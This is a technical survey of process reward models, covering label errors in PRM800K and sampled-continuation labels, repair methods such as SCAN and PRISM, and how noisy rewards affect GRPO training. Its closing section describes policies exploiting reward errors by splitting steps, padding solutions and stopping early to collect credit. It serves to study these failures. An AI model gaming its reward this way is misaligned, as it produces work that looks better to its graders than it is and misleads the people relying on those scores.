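Researchers usually judge other labels against PRM800K, the human-labelled dataset of Lightman and colleagues, but estimates of its own error rate differ widely. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) estimates that about 20% of PRM800K's labels are wrong, while *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026) estimates 5 to 8%.

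Both figures are hard to trace. Gupta and Joshi, who surveyed errors in reward checkers, credit theirs to *DeepSeekMath* without saying who rechecked the labels or what counted as an error. Guo gives no source for the range and uses it in a formula for how many more examples a verifier needs if it learns from final answers instead of step labels. For mathematics problems of average length, the formula predicts 5.4 times as many if the step labels are perfect and 4.1 times as many if 6.5% are wrong. Guo measured 4.8 times as many, which the formula would predict if about 3% of the labels were wrong.

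It also matters whether an estimate counts labels or solutions. The filtered dataset has nearly 11 labels per solution. If errors were independent and 5 to 8% of labels were wrong, 42 to 59% of solutions would contain at least one error. If 20% of labels were wrong, 91% of solutions would. But if 20% is the share of solutions that contain a wrong label, about 2% of labels are wrong. An audit could also have used the raw release, which has 1,085,590 labels, about a third more than Lightman and colleagues trained on.

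Two other figures are easy to mistake for error rates. Uesato and colleagues discarded a fifth of their data, so the PRM was not trained on it. Lightman and colleagues required 75% agreement from new annotators, but this seems to apply to whole questions. An annotator can fail a question by misjudging one step in ten, so agreement on single steps was probably much higher.

### Why sampled labels go wrong

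A more basic problem with labels from sampled continuations is that they measure whether a model can finish the solution. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, describe two kinds of resulting error. A false positive is a wrong step that gets a good label because the model later corrects it, as when a continuation of the bakery problem discards 16/80 and starts again. A false negative is a right step that gets a bad label because the model fails later, as it usually would after writing out $3^{100}$ in full.

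Both errors depend on the model that writes the continuations. A strong model more often reaches the right answer after a wrong step, and a weak one more often fails after a right step. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared the labels from four models with human labels. It also measured each model's self-confidence on a problem, meaning the share of its own attempts that reach the right answer. Labels that flagged an error too early came mostly from problems with low self-confidence. For the stronger Qwen models, labels that flagged an error too late came mostly from problems with high self-confidence.

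*Beyond the First Error* (2025) points out that models that reason at length and check their own work make false positives more common. It also reports that labelling about a million steps with eight continuations each took roughly 23,040 hours on A100 GPUs, or 83 seconds per step.

Chance adds further errors. If a single continuation succeeds with probability $r$, the usual hard label, which needs only one success among $N$ continuations, is positive with probability

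$$1-(1-r)^N$$

If a correct step has a prefix value of 0.3, all four continuations fail with probability $0.7^4$, or 24%, and the step is then labeled wrong. The table shows how often a step gets a positive label.

| Prefix value | 4 continuations | 8 continuations | 16 continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19% | 34% | 56% |
| 0.1 | 34% | 57% | 81% |
| 0.3 | 76% | 94% | 99.7% |

With more continuations, the sound step with a value of 0.3 is more likely to be labeled positive, but so are wrong steps from which the model occasionally recovers. Soft labels avoid this bias but are noisy. With four continuations and a prefix value of 0.3, their standard error is 0.23.

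Xie and colleagues compared hard labels with human labels from the PRM800K test set, using seven models to write the continuations. The hard labels matched the human labels on only 61.0 to 66.5% of steps. The reported F1 scores imply that neither label applies to more than about 60% of these steps, so always guessing the more common one would do almost as well. Larger models didn't produce more accurate labels. Labels from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model matched the human labels on 63.1% of steps, compared with 65.5% for a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model.

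*Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a much lower error rate for programming. People checked 450 step labels and corrected 46 (10.2%). The labelling rule was stricter because it considered how a step changed the estimated chance of success. But the checkers also started from the existing labels, which makes agreement more likely than labelling from scratch would.

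### What PRMs learn from these labels

For ProcessBench, people marked the first error, if any, in 3,400 solutions to problems ranging from grade-school arithmetic (GSM8K) to olympiad mathematics (OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH). The benchmark's F1 score heavily penalizes a PRM that accepts nearly every solution. In results listed by Ding and colleagues, a prompted 7-billion-parameter Qwen model accepts every flawless GSM8K solution but finds the first error in only 15.5% of flawed ones. The two rates average 58%, but the F1 score is 26.8.

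PRMs trained on sampled labels often miss errors. On Omni-MATH, a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data accepted 95.0% of flawless solutions but found the first error in only 4.0% of flawed ones. A PRM trained on PRM800K accepted 86.3% of flawless solutions and found the first error in 29.8% of flawed ones. In an example from Xie and colleagues, their PRM trained on sampled labels gave a score of 0.89 to a step that treated 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37. The same PRM gave only 0.40 to a step that correctly converted 212 in base 3 to 23 in decimal.

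Collecting more sampled labels did not close the gap with human labels. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues gathered about 500,000 problems with six to eight solutions each and sampled eight continuations per step, using models with 7 and 72 billion parameters. PRMs trained on these labels were still much worse at finding errors than one trained on the human-labeled PRM800K.

To reduce label errors, they used a consensus filter, which keeps a solution for training only if the sampled labels and a language model judge agree about its errors. A wrong step is then marked correct only if both methods miss the mistake. The 7-billion-parameter PRM they released, trained on 1.5 million examples, scored 73.5 on ProcessBench.

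However, the filter needs a judge that can already find errors. QwQ-32B-Preview, a general reasoning model from 2024, scored 71.5 on ProcessBench without PRM training, so a small PRM may mostly be learning to find errors that a large judge can already find. Training the small PRM can still be worthwhile because PRMs are fast. On four GPUs, the PRMs of Ding and colleagues scored 44 solutions per second, while a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model that wrote out its checks scored one every two seconds.

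Filtering also changes which solutions remain. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that a consensus filter shifted the length distribution of the training solutions, which hurt generative PRMs on data from many subjects. In a separate test, randomly flipping PRM800K labels seriously hurt PRMs that only output a score, but generative PRMs, which write a critique first, were robust to it in mathematics.

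### Choosing better training data

SCAN drops problems on which the model has low self-confidence, because sampled labels are least reliable there. It estimates self-confidence from 64 or 128 solutions that the model writes for each of 7,500 MATH problems. For the remaining problems, it accepts every step as correct in solutions with a correct answer and samples continuations only for solutions with a wrong answer.

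The flagged step often comes a step or two after the actual error, so SCAN also softens the labels of the two steps before the flagged one. Each label is the share of continuations from that step that succeed, divided by the model's self-confidence (its success rate on the whole problem) and capped at 1. If the model solves a problem 80% of the time but only 40% of continuations from a step succeed, the step's label is 0.5. The division is meant to make labels from strong and weak models comparable.

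Since the new training solutions had no human labels, Ding and colleagues used ProcessBench to estimate the effect of denoising. It reduced the noise ratio from 56.2% to 19.1% for labels from a Llama model and from 51.8% to 29.4% for labels from a Qwen model. Some of this improvement presumably comes from leaving out hard problems. Labelling 197,000 examples took only 375 GPU-hours.

A 7-billion-parameter PRM trained on these examples scored 59.1 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.5 for a PRM trained on the human labels in PRM800K. This comparison is more informative than the one in the abstract, which uses a baseline of 19.9, the score of the untrained model when prompted to find errors. SCAN's lead over PRM800K came entirely from GSM8K and MATH. On OlympiadBench, it scored 45.9 against 50.7. It found more of the errors there than the PRM trained on human labels but rejected 52% of the error-free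 solutions. In a small check by error type, it caught 15 of 20 calculation errors but only 9 of 20 logical errors.

SCAN also cannot correct wrong labels in solutions that reach the right answer. If the model usually solves the bakery problem, SCAN labels every line of solution B as good, including the one that strikes out the sixes.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, also select training data, but for problems with images. Their dataset has 565,000 solutions with 16 continuations per step, and only 3.6% of its steps are labelled wrong. Many positive labels rest on one or two successes. The method gives each solution the score

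$$\big(p(1-p)+0.05\big)\,R$$

where $p$ is the share of steps with a positive label and $R$ is the average success rate of continuations from those steps. Suppose four of a solution's five steps have positive labels. If continuations from those four steps succeed 80% of the time, the solution scores 0.168. If they succeed 20% of the time, it scores 0.042. A solution with only positive labels scores at most 0.05, because it shows the PRM no mistakes.

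Training on the top-scoring 10% of solutions gave an F1 of 65.5 on a human-labelled benchmark, compared with 65.1 for the full dataset and 62.9 for a random 10%. A second model needed 25% of the data to match full training. Both parts of the selection score mattered. Selecting only for reliable positive labels gave an F1 of 62.8 with a quarter of the data, slightly worse than the 63.4 from random selection.

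Treating steps with very few successes as wrong is a simpler repair, but it made the PRM worse. Requiring at least two successes for a positive label lowered the score from 65.1 to 64.3, and requiring three lowered it to 63.0. Soft labels scored lower still, at 61.5. A step can have a low success rate because it is wrong but the model sometimes recovers, or because it is sound but the problem is hard. A higher threshold mislabels these sound steps as wrong.

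### Correcting the labels

Xie and colleagues try to distinguish these cases by having a language model judge check whether a successful continuation reached the answer by revising the step in question. If it did, the success no longer counts in that step's favor. This deals with false positives from self-correction, but it can't correct the label of a sound step from which every continuation failed.

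With a 7-billion-parameter judge, agreement with human labels rose to between 66.7% and 69.3%, depending on which model wrote the continuations, so nearly a third of the labels were still wrong by this standard.

The next stage uses the PRM to correct its own training data. After a first round of training, the PRM scores every step again. If its score differs from the label by more than a threshold, the score becomes the new label. Training then repeats with thresholds of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Xie and colleagues argue that few errors remain after the judge's corrections, so a strong disagreement probably means the label is wrong. Their own comparison with human labels makes that doubtful, but the procedure still worked. A likely reason is that errors vary between similar steps, so the PRM learns the more common label and can correct the exceptions, though it would not correct errors that appear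 consistently.

The table compares 7-billion-parameter PRMs trained on different labels.

| Training labels | Training examples | Average F1 on ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations (Xie and colleagues) | 128,000 | 30.4 |
| The same, corrected for later revisions | 128,000 | 44.3 |
| The same, then relabelled by the PRM | 128,000 | 57.4 |
| SCAN (Ding and colleagues) | 197,000 | 59.1 |
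| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 |
| Consensus filter (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues) | 1,500,000 | 73.5 |

The repairs made less difference when the PRM was used to choose among solutions. With eight solutions per problem from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the accuracy of Xie and colleagues' PRM rose from 71.5% to 75.9% over the two stages, but a majority vote reached 75.8%. With solutions from a 3-billion-parameter model, the repaired PRM reached 65.4%, slightly below the vote's 66.3%.

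### Are false positives worse than false negatives?

Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, argue that repairs should concentrate on false positives. Suppose a PRM accepts or rejects whole solutions, and a program picks one of the accepted solutions at random. Let $p$ be the share of sampled solutions that are correct, $\alpha$ the false positive rate and $\beta$ the false negative rate. With enough samples, the PRM almost certainly accepts at least one, so the accuracy of the choice approaches the share of accepted solutions that are correct:

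$$\frac{p(1-\beta)}{p(1-\beta)+(1-p)\alpha}$$

If 20% of solutions are correct and the PRM accepts 10% of wrong ones but never rejects a correct one, accuracy can't exceed 71%, however many solutions the program samples. If the PRM instead rejects half of the correct solutions but never accepts a wrong one, accuracy approaches 100% with more samples. The false negatives only mean that the program needs more samples, 22 instead of 11 for a 90% chance of getting an accepted solution.

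This asymmetry holds only when one kind of error is absent. A PRM that accepts 10% of wrong solutions and rejects half of the correct ones has a limit of 56%, so false negatives lower the limit too. The two error rates affect the limit through the ratio $\alpha/(1-\beta)$. Real PRMs give graded scores, and best-of-N selection picks the highest-scoring solution, so errors near the top of the scale are especially important.

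Agrawal and colleagues blame false positives partly on unbalanced data. In PRM800K, 73.1% of steps are labelled correct, although only 14.2% of solutions are correct throughout. On PRMBench, another test of step scoring, the PRM from Zhang, Zheng and colleagues accepted 95% of correct steps but also 69% of wrong ones. This bias is common, but GenPRM-7B, a generative PRM in the same comparison, accepted only 26% of wrong steps and rejected almost half of the correct ones.

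Their method, PRISM, trains the PRM to rank a correct next step above a wrong one after the same partial solution. With scores $r^+$ and $r^-$ for the two steps, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma(r^+-r^-)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. PRM800K provided about 26,000 such pairs. To get more, PRISM takes a later step from the same solution and treats it as a wrong next step. After the bakery solution's first line, for example, "1/4 is 25%" would count as wrong because it comes too early. This needs no new human labels, but it teaches the PRM to reject true statements that skip ahead, so the score no longer measures correctness alone.

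PRISM starts training with pairs that the PRM already ranks correctly by a wide margin, then moves on to closer ones. It discards pairs that the PRM ranks incorrectly, because they make training unstable. These include the false positives that PRISM is supposed to fix, so any improvement on them has to come from training on similar pairs.

Starting from the PRM of Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, PRISM lowered the false positive rate $\alpha$ on PRMBench from 69.3% to 47.1% and raised the false negative rate $\beta$ from 4.3% to 12.7%. The ratio $\alpha/(1-\beta)$ fell from about 0.73 to 0.54, which is a net improvement under the corrected argument. Ordinary training on the same enlarged dataset lowered the false positive rate only to 67.0%, which suggests that the ranking loss was essential.

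On ProcessBench, the tradeoff brought no overall gain, despite the improvement claimed in the abstract. The average F1 score fell from about 73 to 72 by the last round reported. On OlympiadBench, the PRM found the first error in 58.5% of flawed solutions, up from 54.6%, but accepted only 72.6% of error-free ones, down from 85.5%.

Agrawal and colleagues report larger benefits when the PRM chooses solutions, with gains of up to 33% for best-of-N selection and up to 22% for guided search, though the MATH tests used only 100 problems. The gains were especially large for solutions from a Llama model, which writes in a different style from the Qwen model the PRM is based on.

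## What do wrong rewards do to the model being trained?

Even after the best of these repairs, a PRM scores many steps wrongly, so training on its scores rewards some bad steps and penalizes some good ones. Nearly all the research on such errors concerns outcome rewards, where a grader accepts a wrong final answer or rejects a right one. The mathematics is simplest for outcome rewards, and part of it also applies to step rewards.

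### Random errors weaken the signal

Suppose a grader rewards a share $\rho_+$ of wrong answers (the false positive rate) and rejects a share $\rho_-$ of right ones (the false negative rate). Let $r$ be the true reward, 1 or 0, and $\tilde r$ the reward the policy receives. If errors depend only on whether the answer is right, a wrong answer earns $\rho_+$ on average and a right one earns $1-\rho_-$. We can write both cases as

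$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r] = \rho_+ + J\,r, \qquad J = 1-\rho_+-\rho_-$$

$J$ is Youden's index, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. It is 1 for a perfect grader, 0 for one that does no better than chance, and negative for one that rewards wrong answers more often than right ones. The constant $\rho_+$ raises every expected reward equally, so subtracting the group mean removes it. When $J$ is between 0 and 1, the update on average keeps its direction but shrinks to $J$ times its original size.

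With a false positive rate of 0.1 and a false negative rate of 0.2, $J$ is 0.7. If the policy is right half the time, the average reward is 0.45. Before any division by the standard deviation, right answers then get an average advantage of +0.35 and wrong ones −0.35, compared with +0.5 and −0.5 under a perfect grader.

$J$ is a better guide than accuracy. If 80% of answers are wrong, a grader that rejects everything is 80% accurate but has a $J$ of 0. In MATH-500 measurements that Gupta and Joshi collected, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, for a $J$ of 0.90. A language model judge rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, for a $J$ of 0.50.

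GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the size of the effect. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026) proved in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that noise multiplies the average GRPO update by $J\sigma/\tilde\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true rewards and $\tilde\sigma$ that of the observed ones. Dr. GRPO skips the division, so its factor is exactly $J$. The table applies these formulas to the grader with rates of 0.1 and 0.2, assuming large groups.

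| Policy's success rate | Rewarded answers that are right | Signal left in Dr. GRPO | Signal left in GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| 10% | 47% | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| 50% | 89% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 99% | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| 99% | 99.9% | 0.70 | 0.17 |

With a perfect grader, rewards on very hard or very easy problems hardly vary, so GRPO greatly amplifies the few differences when it divides by the rewards' standard deviation. Random grading errors make the rewards vary more, which removes most of this amplification.

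Wrong rewards also cause updates when there is no correct answer to reinforce. If all 16 answers in a group are wrong, a perfect grader produces no update, but a grader with a false positive rate of 0.1 rewards at least one answer in 81% of such groups. These updates cancel out over many groups, though each one pushes the policy toward some wrong answer.

### Learning, drift or collapse

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what happens when GRPO keeps training on such rewards. In the simplest version of their model, the policy gives either a right or a wrong answer to a problem, and its success rate is $p$. The average update to the log-odds of being right is $p(1-p)$ times the gap between the advantages of right and wrong answers. That gap is $J/\tilde\sigma$. Moving the log-odds changes $p$ by another factor of $p(1-p)$, so with learning rate $\eta$

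$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{J}{\tilde\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ decides the direction. The success rate climbs to 1 if $J$ is positive and falls to 0 if $J$ is negative. At $J=0$ there is no trend, and only the randomness of sampling moves the policy. A problem that the policy never solves stays unsolved whatever the value of $J$. The same rule holds with many right and wrong answers.

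Rad and colleagues summarize this as "rate, not fate", meaning that noise with a positive $J$ slows learning but does not change where it ends. As a rule of thumb, they suggest that training takes $1/J$ times as long, or 1.4 times for the grader with rates of 0.1 and 0.2. Their own equation gives a larger slowdown, with training taking 1.6 times as long to go from a 10% to a 90% success rate and 3.9 times as long to go from 90% to 99%.

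An experiment tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems with unit-test results flipped at random. Training used groups of eight solutions and no penalty for drifting from the original model, and each setting was run five times. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on its first attempt.

| $J$ | False positive rate | False negative rate | Problems solved after training |
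|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2% |

The direction of learning changed where the theory predicts. The collapse at $J = -0.1$ is surprisingly complete for a grader that is only slightly misleading, possibly because the training software gave zero reward to answers that exceeded the length limit, which adds false negatives and lowers $J$ further.

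This experiment doesn't test the claim about where learning ends, because training stopped after 1,410 steps, while accuracy was still rising in the runs with a positive $J$. The lower scores with noisy rewards could mean that the model was learning more slowly but would have reached the same accuracy, or that it would have levelled off at a lower one.

At $J = 0.3$, false positives did more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues connect this with a result about late training, but that result suggests that false negatives do more harm, because the policy's failure rate eventually shrinks like $1/t^2$ without them and only like $1/t$ with them.

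The equation resolves the conflict because $\tilde\sigma$ depends on the success rate. On a problem that the policy solves 13% of the time, it learns 2.3 times as fast from a grader with only false negatives as from one with only false positives if groups are very large, and about 25% faster with groups of eight. The order reverses above a success rate of 50%, so false positives should slow learning more on problems the policy mostly fails, and false negatives on those it mostly solves.

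### When noise lowers the final accuracy

Many developers add a penalty for drifting from the original model, and then noise does change where learning ends. Training settles where the pull of the reward balances the pull of the penalty. Noise weakens only the reward, so the balance moves back toward the original model. El Mansouri and colleagues proved that the final success rate is strictly lower than with perfect rewards. In their analysis it satisfies

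$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{1-p_{\text{ref}}} + \frac{J}{\lambda\tilde\sigma}$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model's success rate and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. If the original model solves a problem 30% of the time and $\lambda=2$, a perfect grader leads to a success rate of 54%. The grader with rates of 0.1 and 0.2 leads to 47%, and longer training does not help. Rad and colleagues also found that a drift penalty makes the endpoint depend on $J$.

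El Mansouri and colleagues then flipped rewards at random while training small models with Dr. GRPO. They also tested a correction, which replaces each observed reward with

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \rho_+}{J}$$

With rates of 0.1 and 0.2, a reward of 1 becomes 1.29 and a reward of 0 becomes −0.14. Right answers then earn 1 on average and wrong answers earn 0, as they would with a perfect grader. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K for the two smallest models and on MATH for the others. $J$ is 0.7 at one noise level and 0.3 at the other.

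| Model | No noise | Rates 0.1 and 0.2 | The same, corrected | Rates 0.3 and 0.4 | The same, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 74.3% | 69.4% | 71.2% | 62.2% | 68.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 65.7% | 59.8% | 71.0% | 50.2% | 54.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.8% | 51.0% | 51.7% | 52.6% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.2% | 39.5% | 45.2% | 24.9% | 31.6% |

$J$ does not determine how much accuracy a model loses. The heavier noise barely lowered Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy but cut Qwen3-4B's by more than half. Some of the damage may come from the training setup, which left out PPO-style clipping. Gupta and Joshi note that restoring it in a short test raised the noisy baseline's accuracy by about 6 points.

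The correction helped in every row, but it only rescales the advantages. Since it uses the same two rates for every problem, subtracting the group mean removes $\rho_+$ and leaves every advantage multiplied by $1/J$. This is the same as taking larger steps with a weaker drift penalty. If the original penalty was too strong or the steps too small, that would explain how Llama-3.2-1B could do better with corrected noise than with perfect rewards. Ordinary GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the correction, so El Mansouri and colleagues also have to estimate the true standard deviation.

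With real reward models, the correction raised GSM8K accuracy by 2.3 to 6.7 points in the Dr. GRPO runs. To estimate the error rates, the team set aside 20% of the data and altered numbers in half of the correct answers to make them wrong. A policy's own mistakes are probably harder to spot than these altered numbers, so the actual false positive rates may be higher than estimated.

### Flipping every reward for a question

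The experiments so far flipped each reward independently. *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) instead flipped all the rewards for some questions, so the rewards for a question were either all correct or all wrong. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% when 40% of the questions had flipped rewards, compared with 75.9% without flips. At 50%, where $J$ is 0, the model did not learn.

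This is remarkable tolerance of wrong rewards for a $J$ of 0.2. However, accuracy started at only 4.8%, so much of the rise probably came from learning the expected answer format, which is easy to learn even from poor rewards. The result also depends on the model. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards for 30% of questions were flipped, although a $J$ of 0.4 should only slow learning.

In another experiment, described by Gupta and Joshi, Plesner and colleagues found that flipping all the rewards in a group did less harm than flipping single rewards. With up to 15% of groups flipped, the best validation reward stayed within 2 points of the clean run, while flipping 10% of single rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. This is probably because flipping every reward in a group of eight wrong answers leaves the rewards equal. If only one of the eight flips, that answer gets an advantage of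 +2.6.

Results from Qwen2.5 models also call for caution. Gupta and Joshi report that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, almost as much as the 29.1 points from correct rewards. Random rewards have a $J$ of 0 and should teach the model nothing. The model may have already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that gains from noisy or random rewards do not transfer to Llama and OLMo models. Researchers still dispute why random rewards help Qwen models, but higher accuracy on an old benchmark is weak evidence that a policy learned from its rewards.

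### Wrong answers that the policy already favors

A wrong answer key causes a different kind of error from a random flip, because it rewards the same wrong answer every time. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied keys made from a model's own mistakes. They found that 16.4% of the labels were right in a dataset that earlier work had treated as entirely wrong. They removed these and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining 12,769 problems, which had wrong answers.

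The model trained on incorrect labels scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC than when it was trained on correct labels. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. Because the incorrect labels came from answers this model tends to give, it earned 149% more reward on average than with correct labels. It also wrote shorter solutions, and when given several attempts per problem, it solved fewer problems than before training.

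With 10% of labels wrong, scores fell by only 1.5 points on average, so "destructive" is a strong word for the effect at low error rates. But the drop grew steadily with the share of wrong labels, and better algorithms did not prevent it. With half the labels wrong, five variants of GRPO all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO trained on clean data, including one that corrected for noise using the true error rate, which Zhu and Kang supplied.

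They found similar losses from human mistakes. In a random sample of 600 training examples for turning questions into database queries, 372 had errors. Models with 32 to 685 billion parameters were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate after training on the original examples than after training on corrected versions.

*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of wrong label. An active label is a wrong answer that the policy sometimes gives, so training reinforces it. An inactive label is a wrong answer that the policy never gives, so all its answers to the question get a reward of 0 and produce no update.

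Calculating $J$ separately for each question shows why the difference matters. If a question's label is wrong, right answers never earn a reward, so the true positive rate is 0. If the label is also inactive, the false positive rate is 0 too, and so is $J$. But suppose the policy is right 60% of the time and gives the labeled wrong answer 20% of the time. Half of its wrong answers then earn a reward, so $J$ is −0.5. The theory of Rad and colleagues predicts collapse on that question, even if $J$ is well above 0 over the whole dataset.

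Yang, Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems with different shares of wrong labels. They used text the model was unlikely to write as inactive labels, and a wrong answer from the model's current samples as active ones. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks and on three general and scientific ones.

| Labels | Mathematics, inactive | Mathematics, active | Other subjects, inactive | Other subjects, active |
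|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% wrong | 44.5% | 38.2% | 60.9% | 56.8% |
| 50% wrong | 36.1% | 35.5% | 57.2% | 49.1% |
| 90% wrong | 36.2% | 21.7% | 51.8% | 25.8% |
| Untrained model | 24.8% | 24.8% | 27.7% | 27.7% |

With 90% inactive labels, only 80 problems had a usable label, yet the model did as well on mathematics as it did with 400 usable labels. With 90% active labels, it ended up worse than before training. At 50%, models trained with the two kinds of label scored almost the same in mathematics but 8 points apart in other subjects, so testing only on mathematics, the training subject, would have missed most of the damage. These active labels are harsher than a fixed answer key because the program chose a new wrong answer whenever the policy changed.

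The damage also appeared late in training. Accuracy on mislabeled problems at first rose about as fast as on the others, presumably because skills learned on correctly labeled problems carried over, but later it fell behind. Short experiments may therefore make training look more robust to wrong labels than it is.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues use the early phase to repair labels. They replace a problem's label with the policy's most common answer if that answer stays the same over time and becomes more common. With 50% active labels, this raised mathematics accuracy from 35.5% to 41.9%. With 90%, it only returned the model to about its starting accuracy.

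Labels that the policy rarely matches can still do harm. When Zhu and Kang replaced every label with a random integer from 1 to 1,000, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. The policy probably rarely matched most of these labels, but with no correct labels left, its only rewards came from accidental matches. In Yang, Zhu and colleagues' experiment, the correct labels still provided a useful signal.

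Gupta and Joshi, who reviewed 58 studies, explain most of the apparent contradictions by separating random errors from systematic ones. The chance of a random error depends only on whether the answer is right, while the chance of a systematic error also depends on something else about the question or the response, such as a wrong answer key or the answer's format. Random errors mostly slow learning, though they lower final accuracy under a drift penalty or a fixed budget. Systematic errors that the policy cannot exploit gradually reduce accuracy or do limited harm. The worst errors are false positives that the policy can learn to trigger, which can make training collapse even if they are rare at first.

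This explains why Lv and colleagues found robustness while Zhu and Kang found serious damage. Lv and colleagues flipped rewards, whereas Zhu and Kang rewarded the mistakes the model made most often. It doesn't explain why Llama-3.1-8B collapsed under random flips. The evidence is also narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

### From answers to steps

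No experiment appears to have added errors to step labels at a controlled rate during policy training. Zhu and Kang leave process rewards to future work. The discussion below is therefore mostly inferred from results on outcome rewards.

If each step gets credit only for its own score, the algebra is the same as for answers. Suppose a labeler is right on 95% of sound steps and 95% of wrong ones, with independent errors. Then $J$ is 0.9 for every step, and the average credit shrinks by only a tenth. But if a solution earns a reward only when every step passes, a correct ten-step solution earns it about 60% of the time ($0.95^{10}$).

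| Steps in the solution | Correct solution passes in full | $J$ against a solution with one wrong step | $J$ for each step's own score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 0.57 | 0.9 |
| 30 | 21% | 0.20 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.6% | 0.006 | 0.9 |

In theory the policy would still learn in every row, but with a $J$ of 0.006 the signal would be too weak to distinguish from sampling noise. Methods that stop giving credit at the first flagged error have a milder version of this problem. A sound tenth step keeps its credit only 60% of the time, because the labeler may already have flagged one of the nine steps before it.

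Adding up step scores avoids this exponential loss but accumulates noise from every step. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for REINFORCE, independent reward errors with an average of zero leave the average update unchanged. The extra variance they cause is at most proportional to the number of steps and falls as more attempts are sampled. The paper is not about language models, but its theorem covers any policy that meets the usual mathematical conditions. The theorem applies to random flips once we separate out the factor $J$ and the constant $\rho_+$. That constant cancels only if all solutions have the same number of steps. Otherwise, each additional wrong step earns $\rho_+$ on average, which favors longer solutions.

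Timor and colleagues also proved that errors that depend on the state or action can add a bias that more samples cannot remove. Most PRM errors are of this kind. A frozen PRM that scores all steps in one pass always gives the same text the same score, so if it scores a fallacy as correct, it will do so every time the fallacy appears in that context. Zhu and Kang make a similar objection to the experiment of Lv and colleagues, because practical answer checkers are also deterministic.

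Random errors in the labels may do less harm than errors in the finished PRM, since a PRM learns from many similar steps. If 10% of labels flip at random, a PRM that fits them perfectly gives a score of 0.82 to a step that is sound with probability 0.9, and 0.26 to one that is sound with probability 0.2. The sounder step still scores higher, but the difference shrinks by 20%. The flipped labels also make training noisier. By a formula from Li and colleagues, the average squared gradient for the first of these steps rises from 0.09 to 0.154 (in units of the squared length of its feature vector), of which 0.1 is pure noise.

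This averaging does not remove systematic errors like those Xie and colleagues describe in labels from sampled continuations. In the bakery problem, for example, such labels are the same for striking out the sixes and dividing by 16, so $J$ is 0 for that choice. If a PRM accepted the fallacy 98% of the time and the division 95%, $J$ would be −0.03. Training would then slowly make the fallacy more likely, even if the PRM judged other steps very accurately.

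The same calculation gives a rough idea of how good current PRMs are. On PRMBench, the PRM of Zhang, Zheng and colleagues has a $J$ of only 0.26, which PRISM raised to 0.40. If the errors were random, a policy that credits each step with its own score would get about 50% more signal from the improved PRM. But PRMBench uses steps chosen to test PRMs, so $J$ could be higher or lower on the steps a policy writes.

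The closest evidence from policy training comes from natural disagreement between graders. *Cliff* (2026) trains a policy on a teacher model's judgments of its reasoning and compares those judgments with an automatic check of the final answer. The two agreed on 85 to 90% of responses, and on fewer when the teacher was weaker. The teacher is supposed to reject a right answer that rests on bad reasoning, so the remaining 10 to 15% is not an error rate. To measure the effect of wrong step labels, an experiment would have to start with steps that people have checked, flip a known share of the labels, and compare random flips with errors that always affect the same kind of step.

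## How do models exploit step rewards, and what limits it?

The most harmful errors in a PRM are those the policy can learn to trigger. Policies have exploited these errors by earning rewards for easy steps, stopping before they could make a mistake, padding their solutions, and copying the style of good ones.

### Collecting high-scoring steps

Process-supervised GRPO adds up step scores, so it rewards the policy for splitting steps. If the policy splits each of the three lines of bakery solution A into two shorter, correct lines, the credit for the first line rises from 2.54 to 4.24, although the mathematics is the same.

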